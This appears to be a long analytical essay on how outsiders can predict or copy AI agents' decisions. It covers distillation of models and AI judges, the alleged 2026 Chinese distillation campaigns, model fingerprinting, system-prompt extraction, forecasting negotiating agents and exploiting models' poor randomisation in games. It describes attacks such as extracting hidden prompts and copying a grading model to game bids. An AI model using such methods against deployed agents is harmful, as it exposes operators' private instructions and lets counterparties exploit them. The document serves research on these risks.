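When ChatGPT became popular, many developers tried to reproduce it cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, training copies with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters initially judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving showed little or no improvement unless the training data contained many examples of the same task. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and used them even when their answers were wrong.

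The surrogates did improve at a narrow task when the researchers trained them on ChatGPT's answers to that kind of question. This is encouraging for an adversary who wants to predict only one kind of decision. *Model Leeching* (Birch et al., 2023) focused on reading comprehension, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage. A much smaller surrogate, trained on answers that cost $50 in query fees, gave exactly the same answer as GPT-3.5 Turbo 73% of the time.

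Smaller models can copy a larger model's ability better than pessimists expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1 with the steps leading to the answer. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The written steps let the smaller models learn methods as well as answers. DeepSeek discarded reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This makes sense for building a capable model, but it removes the mistakes that a faithful copy would need to learn.

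### JudgeStealer

The most detailed recent measurements of fidelity come from copying AI judges, models that grade the work of other systems or people. An outsider such as a supplier might use a copy to test several versions of a bid before submitting the one that scores best. In *JUDGESTEALER* (August 2026), Sun, Lin and colleagues copied the judgments of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a specialised grading model.

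The researchers asked each target to score an answer from 1 to 10, choose the better of two answers or declare a tie, and rank three answers. The questions came from two public collections, Alpaca and GPT4All, and 25 different language models wrote the answers. The copier had access only to the target's final output, not its probabilities.

To save queries, the copier asked the target only for scores. If the target scores three answers 8, 6 and 3, the copier can infer how they rank and which wins each comparison. This works because the targets were fairly consistent. The winner implied by the scores matched the target's direct choice 88.7% of the time on average. The main experiments with GPT-5.4 used 600 queries, enough to cover 200 questions with three answers each.

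The program picked the first 80 questions at random and the rest in batches of 20, retraining the surrogate after each batch. It favoured questions that differed from earlier ones and questions on which the surrogate was uncertain. It also looked for cases where the surrogate changed its judgment when the program padded an answer with empty words or swapped the order of two answers. On GPT4All, this selection raised agreement with GPT-5.4 on the better of two answers only modestly, from 74.0% to 78.3%. A final round of training on scoring, comparing and ranking together mattered more for the scores. Without it, exact agreement on scores fell from 36.1% to 24.0%, because the surrogate had lost some of its ability to score while being trained to compare and rank.

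The table shows agreement on GPT4All questions. The surrogate in the first four rows has 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and the one in the last row has 32 billion.

| Target | Same score | Score within one point | Same choice between two | Same ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 61% | 78% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 67% | 81% | 60% |
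| Qwen3-235B | 35% | 64% | 86% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54% | 73% | 87% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, larger surrogate | 48% | 73% | 86% | 80% |

The paper's headline figure of 73.3% for scoring is the best result with a small surrogate, and it counts a score as correct if it is within one point of the target's. The small surrogate's scores differed from GPT-5.4's by 1.6 points on average. The larger surrogate did better with the same data. On Alpaca questions, it matched GPT-5.4's exact score half the time and its choice between two answers 90% of the time. This fits the earlier argument about information, since a few hundred answers can only adjust a surrogate's existing ability to judge answers, and a larger model starts with more of that ability.

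Copying was quick and apparently cheap. The small surrogate took 66 minutes to build on a machine with high-end Nvidia chips. That excludes the time spent querying the target, whose judgments the researchers had collected in advance. They don't report what the queries cost, but if each contained 1,000 tokens and the provider charged $10 per million tokens, 600 queries would cost $6.

Training the surrogate on the target's reasoning may help further. When GPT-5.4 explained each score before giving it, and the surrogate trained on the explanations too, the two models agreed on the better of two GPT4All answers 89% of the time, up from 78%. Exact agreement on scores hardly changed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the reasoning, because asking for an explanation can change the target's judgments as well as the surrogate's.

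Sun and colleagues measured how closely the copies matched the real judge, but didn't directly test whether someone could profit from using them. They never tried to write an answer that the copy rated highly and then check whether the real judge did too. They did test whether three defences could detect or spoil the copying, and none had much effect.

It is also somewhat unclear how good the fidelity is, because the paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.4 gives the same score twice. A 36% match could be far from the best possible or fairly close to it. For choices between two answers, the target's scores agree with its direct comparisons 88.7% of the time, so a surrogate that learned the scores perfectly and chose accordingly would match the target's direct choices only about that often. By that rough standard, the larger surrogate, at 86% to 90%, has little room to improve.

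The paper also doesn't report how often two unrelated judges would agree. The answers came from models as weak as Qwen3-0.6B and as strong as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so many pairs must have had an obvious winner. Suppose half the pairs were easy and the small surrogate got 98% of them right. Its 78% average would then mean it got only 58% of the harder pairs right. A supplier choosing between two good versions of a bid has a harder pair, and 58% is below the two-thirds that the machine seller needed in the earlier example.

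The researchers also had an advantage that outsiders often lack, because they wrote the judging instructions themselves. The surrogate learned how GPT-5.4 judges under those instructions. A company that uses GPT-5.4 to score bids will have its own criteria and probably keeps them private. To copy that judge, a supplier would need hundreds of scores from the company's own system, and submitting 600 bids is likely to attract attention.

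### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Copying on a far larger scale became a political issue in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its language model, Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

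According to Anthropic, the companies mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in training its own model.

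Other American companies made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

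On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to obtain the reasoning its models produce before a final answer, which OpenAI normally hides. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI noticed the activity on July 1, counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had identified 15,000 users by the time it stopped the operation on July 28. The prompts from July 24 and 25 averaged about four per user, so the average account would not have looked unusually busy.

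The US government made the broadest accusation the same month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also say that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took.

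### The dispute over the campaigns

A White House memo in April accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

The published evidence of who was responsible varies in quality. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, shared payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of its July operation to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes it offered no technical evidence for this and declined to share more "for security reasons".

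The joint advisory seems to be wrong in listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, but R1 had been released in January. DeepSeek might have used them for later updates to V3, though the advisory doesn't mention this. The apparent error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details about which models were used to train which, though it doesn't refute the general charge of distillation.

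It is also uncertain how much the copying contributed to the Chinese companies' rapid progress. Anthropic argues that this progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to defend restrictions on chip exports to China, which it has long supported. It doesn't publish any measurement of how much the accused companies' models improved. The 150,000 exchanges that it attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, but the 13 million that it attributes to MiniMax could supply a large share of the data for a model's later training.

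Some American companies object to how the government and Anthropic frame the issue. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Caixin Global, they warn against confusing distillation, an essential development technique, with unauthorised access to data, which they think narrower legal and commercial measures could address. In August, Meta released an open model and highlighted that distillation was used to train it. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when a company uses it on its own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins, and the law doesn't clearly answer it. A compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law defines distillation precisely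 enough for a lawsuit. A bill that would have the government identify and punish unauthorised extraction by foreign companies passed a House committee unanimously in April, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

### What capability campaigns reveal about choices

Even if every accusation is true, the distillation campaigns are weak evidence that outsiders can predict what Claude or GPT will choose. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. His claim is about what the models can do, and none of the public accounts reports how often a distilled model makes the same decision as the original.

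There are reasons to expect a loose match. According to the joint advisory, Moonshot drew on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Where those models' decisions differ, a copy can't match all of them. Developers also filter out answers they consider wrong, then often train the copy further by rewarding success at tasks, which reinforces whatever works, whether or not the original would have done it. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that some copied models resemble the originals in their response patterns and even in how they identify themselves. A model trained on millions of Claude's answers may well make choices closer to Claude's than an unrelated model would, but someone would have to measure this.

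DeepSeek's grading requests come closest to copying Claude's decisions. They resemble the queries in JudgeStealer, but DeepSeek apparently wanted accurate grades for training and didn't need to reproduce Claude's peculiarities.

The campaigns do show that access is not much of an obstacle. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, while the copy of GPT-5.4's judging took 600 queries. An outsider who wants to copy one kind of decision would therefore need about as much traffic as one of those accounts, and could remain an ordinary paying customer.

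A new model release gives a distiller like MiniMax a better model to learn from, but it may make a seller's surrogate outdated.

A seller who can rent the model behind the firm's agent doesn't need to copy that model. But querying the rented model won't reveal the agent's scaffold. The seller has to learn about the scaffold from the agent's behaviour in real negotiations, each of which yields only a few answers.

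## How well can an outsider predict an agent without training a copy of it?

A seller who can't put hundreds of questions to the firm's buying agent can forecast its choices in two other ways. The seller can find out which model the agent runs on, rent the same model and see how it responds to the planned offer. This works only if the rented model has similar instructions and a similar conversation, and the seller and the firm are getting the same version. The seller can also learn from the agent's earlier deals.

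### Identifying the model

Asking an agent which model it runs on doesn't work well. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 8% of the answers named the exact model. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered that it was GPT-4o mini all ten times. An owner can also instruct an agent to give a false name. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) added such an instruction to the prompt, and every model gave the false name.

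Researchers identify models by their habits, which they call fingerprints. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently but that any one model answers in much the same way whatever its prompt and settings. With eight questions, they could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Modified models seem harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the same method to trace 22 suspect models to the models they came from, and the method's first guess was right for only five. If a firm has trained an open model further on its own data, outsiders may therefore find it difficult to identify the original model this way.

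Yan and colleagues developed a test that a website could give to any visiting agent. Many sites make visitors prove that they are human, and the test replaces that step with multiple-choice questions about preferences, such as picking a colour of the rainbow. In 20 trials each, DeepSeek V4 Flash always picked red and Claude Sonnet 5 always picked blue. To identify the model, the site compares the agent's picks with a record of how often each known model chose each option. If one model picks red in 80% of trials and another in 10%, a red answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by eight, and three answers that strong multiply them by 512.

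Ten questions identified the right model out of 25 in 99% of cases on average, and in at least 93% of cases for every model. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 were the hardest to tell apart. The researchers then put seven of the models inside four popular agent programs. One round of ten questions identified the model 94% of the time and three rounds 99.7%, and no agent refused to answer. The choice of program made some difference. One round identified Claude Sonnet 5 only 67% of the time inside OpenClaw, which warns the model not to trust outside content. Preparation cost about $485, and adding another model costs $5 to $17.

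A website's owner may be able to tell which model is driving an agent from its behaviour on the site, without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models as they looked things up on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, then trained a classifier to identify the model. They measured its performance with F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications. The classifier scored above 70% for most models and 96% for the easiest to identify, while guessing would score about 7%. However, a classifier trained on one scaffold did little better than chance on another. Training it on both raised the score to between 74% and 81%. Random delays between actions lowered the classifier's score until the researchers retrained it on recordings with delays.

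In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also collected separate reference data for each scaffold. They gave coding agents tasks that reveal whether the agent checks its own changes, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. They picked the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the scaffold.

These figures assume that the agent's model is on the outsider's list. When Wang and colleagues included models from outside the list, their success rates on listed and unlisted models averaged about 80%. Yan and colleagues tested their method with 20 models on its list and five off it. When they set it to mistakenly reject about 5% of the listed models, it recognised 90% of the unlisted ones as unknown.

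A provider can also disguise a weaker model by training it to imitate the fingerprint of a better one, as *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes. Sellers may themselves be deceived about which model they are selling, because resellers offer cheap access to well-known models and don't always deliver them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits this market for that reason. Still, for an ordinary agent on a well-known model, identifying the model is the easy part of predicting the agent.

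### Inferring the owner's instructions

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a hidden prompt an outsider can recover from chatbots and agents built on GPT-4o. They scored each reconstruction on its general similarity in meaning to the real prompt and the share of key details it contained, such as specialised terms and rules of behaviour. The table gives the results of their best method. The last two rows come from a separate test of a simple defence, an added instruction not to reveal the prompt.

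| Target | Similarity in meaning | Key details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chatbot prompts | 75% | 31% |
| Six agents | 78% to 87% | 4% to 77% |
| Chatbots without the defence | 81% | 50% |
| Chatbots with the defence | 73% | 15% |

A high similarity score doesn't mean that a method recovered the important parts of a prompt. An older method that recovered none of the key details of one phone agent's prompt still scored 74%, presumably because anyone can guess roughly what a phone agent's instructions contain. Scores based on shared wording are even less reliable. In one of the paper's examples, the real prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar. A version that tells it to refuse scored 84 out of 100, while a correct paraphrase scored 27.

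Knowing that the agent buys industrial equipment and should be polite helps the seller very little, but knowing that its ceiling is $6,000 helps a great deal. Longer prompts were also harder to recover, and some of the commercial prompts in the study ran to more than 4,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a recovered prompt makes an agent behave like the original. Agents given prompts recovered by the older methods wrote reasoning similar to the original's, but most did not take the same actions. Only prompts recovered by the new method reproduced a substantial share of the actions. So a seller with a plausible reconstruction of the prompt could end up with a surrogate whose written reasoning resembles that of the firm's agent but whose purchases differ.

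### When the same model chooses differently

The seller's forecast can be wrong even with the right model, because the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured both this variation and the differences between models. He asked five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. The first two rows of the table leave out Mistral, whose service changed during the month, and the last leaves out the comparison between two settings of the same Claude model.

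| Comparison | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same prompt, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

So a month-old answer from the right model was a better guide than a fresh answer from another model. Much of the difference over time appeared after a single day, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the 40 items daily. If the order of a list matters this much, a seller who has only roughly the right prompt should expect to predict less accurately. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the wording of answers is also sensitive to small changes in the request. At temperature zero, 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct when the request stayed identical, and 57% when the researchers altered it slightly.

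The chatbots rarely disagreed about whether an action was good or bad. Scores from two different chatbots had opposite signs in 4.3% of comparisons. Between two runs of the same chatbot, the rate was less than 1% for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found that answers from the same version disagreed with each other 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

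Models choose less consistently between equally reasonable options. Let p be how often a model picks its favourite answer to a question. Across Yan and colleagues' 30 final questions and the seven models they used to design those questions, p² averaged 0.61, so p averaged between 0.61 and 0.78 (the square root of 0.61). Someone who knew every model's favourite answer to every question would therefore predict 61% to 78% of individual picks correctly.

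Rounding errors in the hardware also make an agent harder to predict when it is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these errors barely affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that is certain to accept $5,000 and certain to refuse $7,000 may be in that middle range at $5,800, the price the seller cares about.

The preceding conversation can change which answer a model usually gives. Tian asked the open model Gemma 3 27B for a random digit. It answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation. A seller who had tested the model only in fresh conversations would have confidently predicted 3 and usually been wrong after a long one. Long conversations also make it harder to identify a model. Tian used fresh conversations to calibrate an identification test based on such random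 picks, and the test misclassified Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a different model in 28% of long sessions.

Tian reduced false alarms to 5.6% of sessions by giving the comparison model the same history as the model under test. With this change, the test caught 81% of substituted models after four turns. The seller can copy the messages both sides have seen, but not the agent's private notes or the results of its price lookups.

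Providers also change models without telling anyone. Vasilyev noticed three such changes in 30 days. When Mistral moved his account to a new service, the average size of its model's scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5 and the model's stated confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5, but the interface barely changed except for the names of some options. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became much more neutral, with its share of zero scores rising from its normal level of no more than 2.5% to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments, rated reforms differently and reported a different cut-off date for its knowledge.

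A fixed version name doesn't guarantee that a model's behavior stays the same either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and again in June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers attribute this to an unannounced update, though eight exact zeros could also mean that something in the experiment broke. Broader monitoring suggests that changes are common, but that most services go months without one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services. Of these changes, 34 were in open models, so an outsider who downloads a model's weights can't be sure that a commercial host runs it the same way.

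An update hurts a seller who relies on old transcripts more than one who rents the model, because the rented model usually changes too. But the seller and the buyer may not get the update at the same time. Mistral moved its accounts in stages over several weeks, so during that period they could have been using different systems under the same name.

### Learning from past encounters

A forecaster who works from past behaviour doesn't need to know the model or the prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested this approach in two kinds of game where agents attach written messages to their offers. In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which often loses value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for one item, and either can walk away. Each agent knows how much the item is worth to itself, but only sometimes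 how much it is worth to the other side.

The forecaster learned how agents behave in general from about 62,000 games between 13 language models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All the agents in these games had the same instructions and differed only in the underlying model. The researchers then tested the forecaster on the 91 agents from the student competition, none of which were in its training data and which differed mainly in their scaffolds. Accurate predictions would therefore mean that what it learned from agents with different models carries over to agents with different scaffolds.

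The method turns every decision into a row of a table. Some columns describe the game, including the round, the current offer, the last five offers and replies, and the cost of delay. A few summarise the latest messages as numbers, and others show which agent made the decision. The table goes to TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make predictions from tables in general. It reads up to 3,000 rows from the 13 models with the outcomes filled in, together with the rows from up to 16 earlier games of the target. It then predicts the missing outcome of a new row without further training.

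The last group of columns comes from an "Observer", a small open language model with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers give it the public record of the game and a prompt that leads up to the target's decision. They discard its answer and keep the numbers it computes internally before answering. These numbers encode the situation, and TabPFN can learn from thousands of known outcomes how they relate to what agents do.

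The discarded answers would have been almost useless. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the answers from one Observer, Google's Gemma 2 2B, had an AUC of 0.55 in bargaining and 0.40 in negotiation. In bargaining, the columns that describe the game gave an AUC of 0.756 on their own, 0.767 with the answers added, and 0.793 with the internal numbers added instead.

The next table compares forecasts, based on 16 earlier games, of whether the target will accept an offer. For the direct approach, the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash those games and the current one, and asked what the target would do.

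| Method | AUC in bargaining | AUC in negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| TabPFN without an Observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| TabPFN with the best Observer | 0.831 | 0.852 |

Knowing the individual agent helped much more in bargaining than in negotiation. With one of the Observers, the AUC in bargaining was 0.67 with no earlier games, 0.72 after two, 0.75 after four, 0.79 after eight and 0.83 after 16. In negotiation it rose only from 0.81 with no earlier games to 0.85 after 16. Removing the columns that identify the agent also made more difference in bargaining. With Gemma as the Observer, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.78 in bargaining but by only about 0.01 in negotiation, where the price and the value of walking away largely determine the answer. In such a market, a stranger can predict an agent nearly as well as someone who has dealt with it 16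 times, so an owner gains little by hiding the agent's past deals.

The forecaster also predicted the size of the target's next offer. With 16 games and an Observer, its typical error on a $10,000 split was $473, compared with $552 without the Observer. In negotiation, the Observer made no clear difference because the earlier offers already predicted the next one well. Gemini's direct forecasts in bargaining were less accurate than always guessing the average offer.

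An error of $473 can easily erase the profit from acting on a forecast. Suppose a bargainer can take $4,500 of the $10,000 now, but expects the other agent to offer $6,000 on its next turn, two rounds from now. If each round of delay costs 10%, the $6,000 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × $6,000 = $4,860 today, which is $360 more than the current offer. But if the forecast is $473 too high, the future offer is worth $383 less today, and waiting leads to a $23 loss. If delay cost nothing, the same forecast would be much more useful.

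The comparison with direct prompting may somewhat understate how well language models can predict agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model, and in the main test it answered without reasoning first. The researchers let it reason in a small trial with five agents per game. In bargaining after eight games, its AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.86, as good as the full method on the same agents. After 16 games it reached 0.81, against 0.88 for the full method. In negotiation, reasoning helped when the model had seen no earlier games but made its forecasts worse after 16. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test a comparable model.

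The experiment has other limits as evidence about real buyers. All the targets ran on the same small model family, and they played only 18 versions of the two games. The accuracy figures cover only agents with enough data. For replies, that was 72 agents in bargaining and 39 in negotiation, and for offers it was 78 and 20. The offer test also left out agents whose offers hardly varied, which should have been the easiest to predict. Each revised version of an agent counted as a new agent, so the forecaster never had to predict a target that had changed since its 16 past games, as a real seller often would have to.

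Shapira and colleagues didn't measure the profit from such forecasts. That would require having two bargainers play against the same agents, one with the forecasts and one without. The researchers do warn that someone could use the method to learn when an agent makes concessions and exploit the pattern, and they suggest norms for disclosing when one side is modelling the other.

### Can one language model predict another?

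Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast the student agents poorly even though many of them ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested more directly how well language models predict themselves and each other. It trained a model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to make the same predictions using the same record of its behaviour. Every model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. The researchers concluded that models have some access to information about themselves that doesn't appear in their behaviour.

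If so, an outsider with a different model would be at a lasting disadvantage, however much data they had. But similarity is a simpler explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work which found that models predict other models better the more similar they are in behaviour or design. A model is most similar to itself, and that work found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce.

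*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a replication from August 2026, also found no evidence that models have special access to their own behaviour. It trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how a model would behave. Each model learned from data about itself and from the same kind of data about the other. The training greatly improved the forecasts, and a model that had studied the other predicted it as well as that model predicted itself. This suggests an outsider can make up for not being the target by collecting enough examples of its behaviour. But both models were small, and the researchers note that earlier results were mixed.

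The dispute matters less to a seller who can rent the target's model, because the seller can ask that model about itself or, better, run it. It matters more when the firm uses its own private model. If similarity is what counts, the seller should then use the most similar model available rather than the most capable one.

Another model can predict an agent well when most models would make the same choice. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a way to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it. Let r be the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c the highest correlation any forecast could reach given measurement noise. At most about 1 − (r/c)² of the predictable variation in the model's behaviour is specific to it. If r is 0.72 and c is 0.9, that limit is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and the average of the other models accounts for the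 remaining 64%.

A small change in a question can greatly change this share. Yan and colleagues asked four models from different companies which of six animals is the most iconic symbol of Africa, and all four chose the lion in 20 out of 20 trials. When asked just to choose an African animal from the same list, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe every time, Claude Sonnet 5 usually picked the elephant, Gemini 3.7 Flash usually picked the zebra, and Kimi K2.6 stayed with the lion. Any of these models would have predicted the others perfectly on the first question and very badly on the second. Similarly, a seller can use almost any model to predict that a buying agent will take the cheaper of two identical machines, but the agent's choice between two equally good ones may depend on which model it uses.

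An agent can also make itself easier to predict by explaining its decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its other answers, compared with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The paper presents this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, contrary to the August replication. Whether or not they do, a buying agent that tells the seller why it refused $5,800 may help the seller predict its other decisions.

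## How much can an opponent win from an AI player's habits?

The gain from predicting an AI system is easier to measure in simple games than in bargaining. The rules of a simple game fix every payoff, so we can calculate what an opponent would win against a player with no exploitable habits.

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins $1 from the other player if the choices are the same and pays $1 if they differ. A matcher who predicts the other player's choice with accuracy p makes an average profit of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars a round, which is 20 cents at 60% accuracy and 80 cents at 90%. The matcher breaks even at 50% accuracy because wins and losses are the same size.

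The other player can hold every predictor to 50% accuracy by choosing heads and tails with equal probability, independently of anything the opponent can see. This mixed strategy is the equilibrium. Alternating heads and tails also produces half of each, but an opponent who notices the pattern can then win every round. Shops timing their sales and tax offices choosing whom to audit have a similar reason to be unpredictable.

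### Six models in an uneven game

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether language models can play this way. It covered three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The commercial models are among their companies' smaller ones, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

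The game was a version of matching pennies with one unusually large prize. Each cell of the table shows what the two players, Row and Column, earn.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

Row can win $80 by playing Top, but if Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right, which leaves Row with $10. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, so Column expects $15 from either action. Column plays Left one time in eight, so Row expects $18.75 from either action (for Top, ⅛ × $80 + ⅞ × $10). If Row's top prize is k times the base prize of $10, Column should play Left with probability 1/k, but Row should still play Top half the time, whatever k is. A player's safe odds therefore depend on the opponent's prizes, not its own.

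Foster tested k at 2, 4 and 8 and the base prize at $10, $100 and $1,000. He wrote 12 versions of each prompt, varying the letters that named the actions and the order in which they were listed. Each open model answered every version 40 times and each commercial model 10 times, each time in a new conversation. The prompt described the opponent only as another participant, and no real money changed hands.

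When the models reasoned before answering and k was 8, they played Top, the option with the big prize, in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. People did much the same in the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game, where 96% chose Top. A Column player who expects Top earns $20 a game instead of $15.

The models often worked out equilibrium odds and then argued for a single action. Foster read a sample of 68 replies, and all 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku did this, though a few got the odds wrong. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

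That answer is reasonable for the question the model was given. Like the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, a player whose options look equally good has no reason to prefer a coin toss, and the prompt described a one-time game with a stranger. The habit leads to large losses when the same model makes the same decision for many owners and an opponent has seen some of its other answers.

The order of the options mattered most when k was 2, where the prizes make Top and Bottom equally attractive to Row. Gemma picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96% of the time. Foster listed each action first in half the prompts, so the overall share of Top was close to 50%, the same as in perfect equilibrium play. But an opponent who could see the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice.

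Foster also calculated how often two replies to the same prompt agreed, treating them as agents run by two different owners on the same model. With k at 8, two Row players made the same choice 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% in equilibrium, so anyone who had played against one of these agents could have roughly predicted what the next would do.

### What an opponent could earn

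To measure how much an opponent could win from these habits, Foster randomly split each prompt's replies into two halves. He used one half to find the action that would earn the opponent the most, and the other half to measure what that action earned. Splitting the replies keeps chance patterns from inflating the opponent's measured winnings. For the commercial models, the opponent had only five replies per prompt to learn from.

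He then repeated the experiment with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to use it and how to turn the number into a choice. The gains in the table are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all prizes and prompts.

| Model | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool available | Decisions that used the tool when k was 4 or 8 |
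|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 62% |

An opponent's gain depended less on how predictable a model was than on which mistake it made. As Column, Gemini played Right in every reply when k was 8, so it was completely predictable. But a Row player who knows this earns $20 instead of $18.75, only 7% more. Nemotron usually played whichever action came first in the prompt, so it played Left in about half the prompts. A Row player who predicts Left in those cases earns $80.

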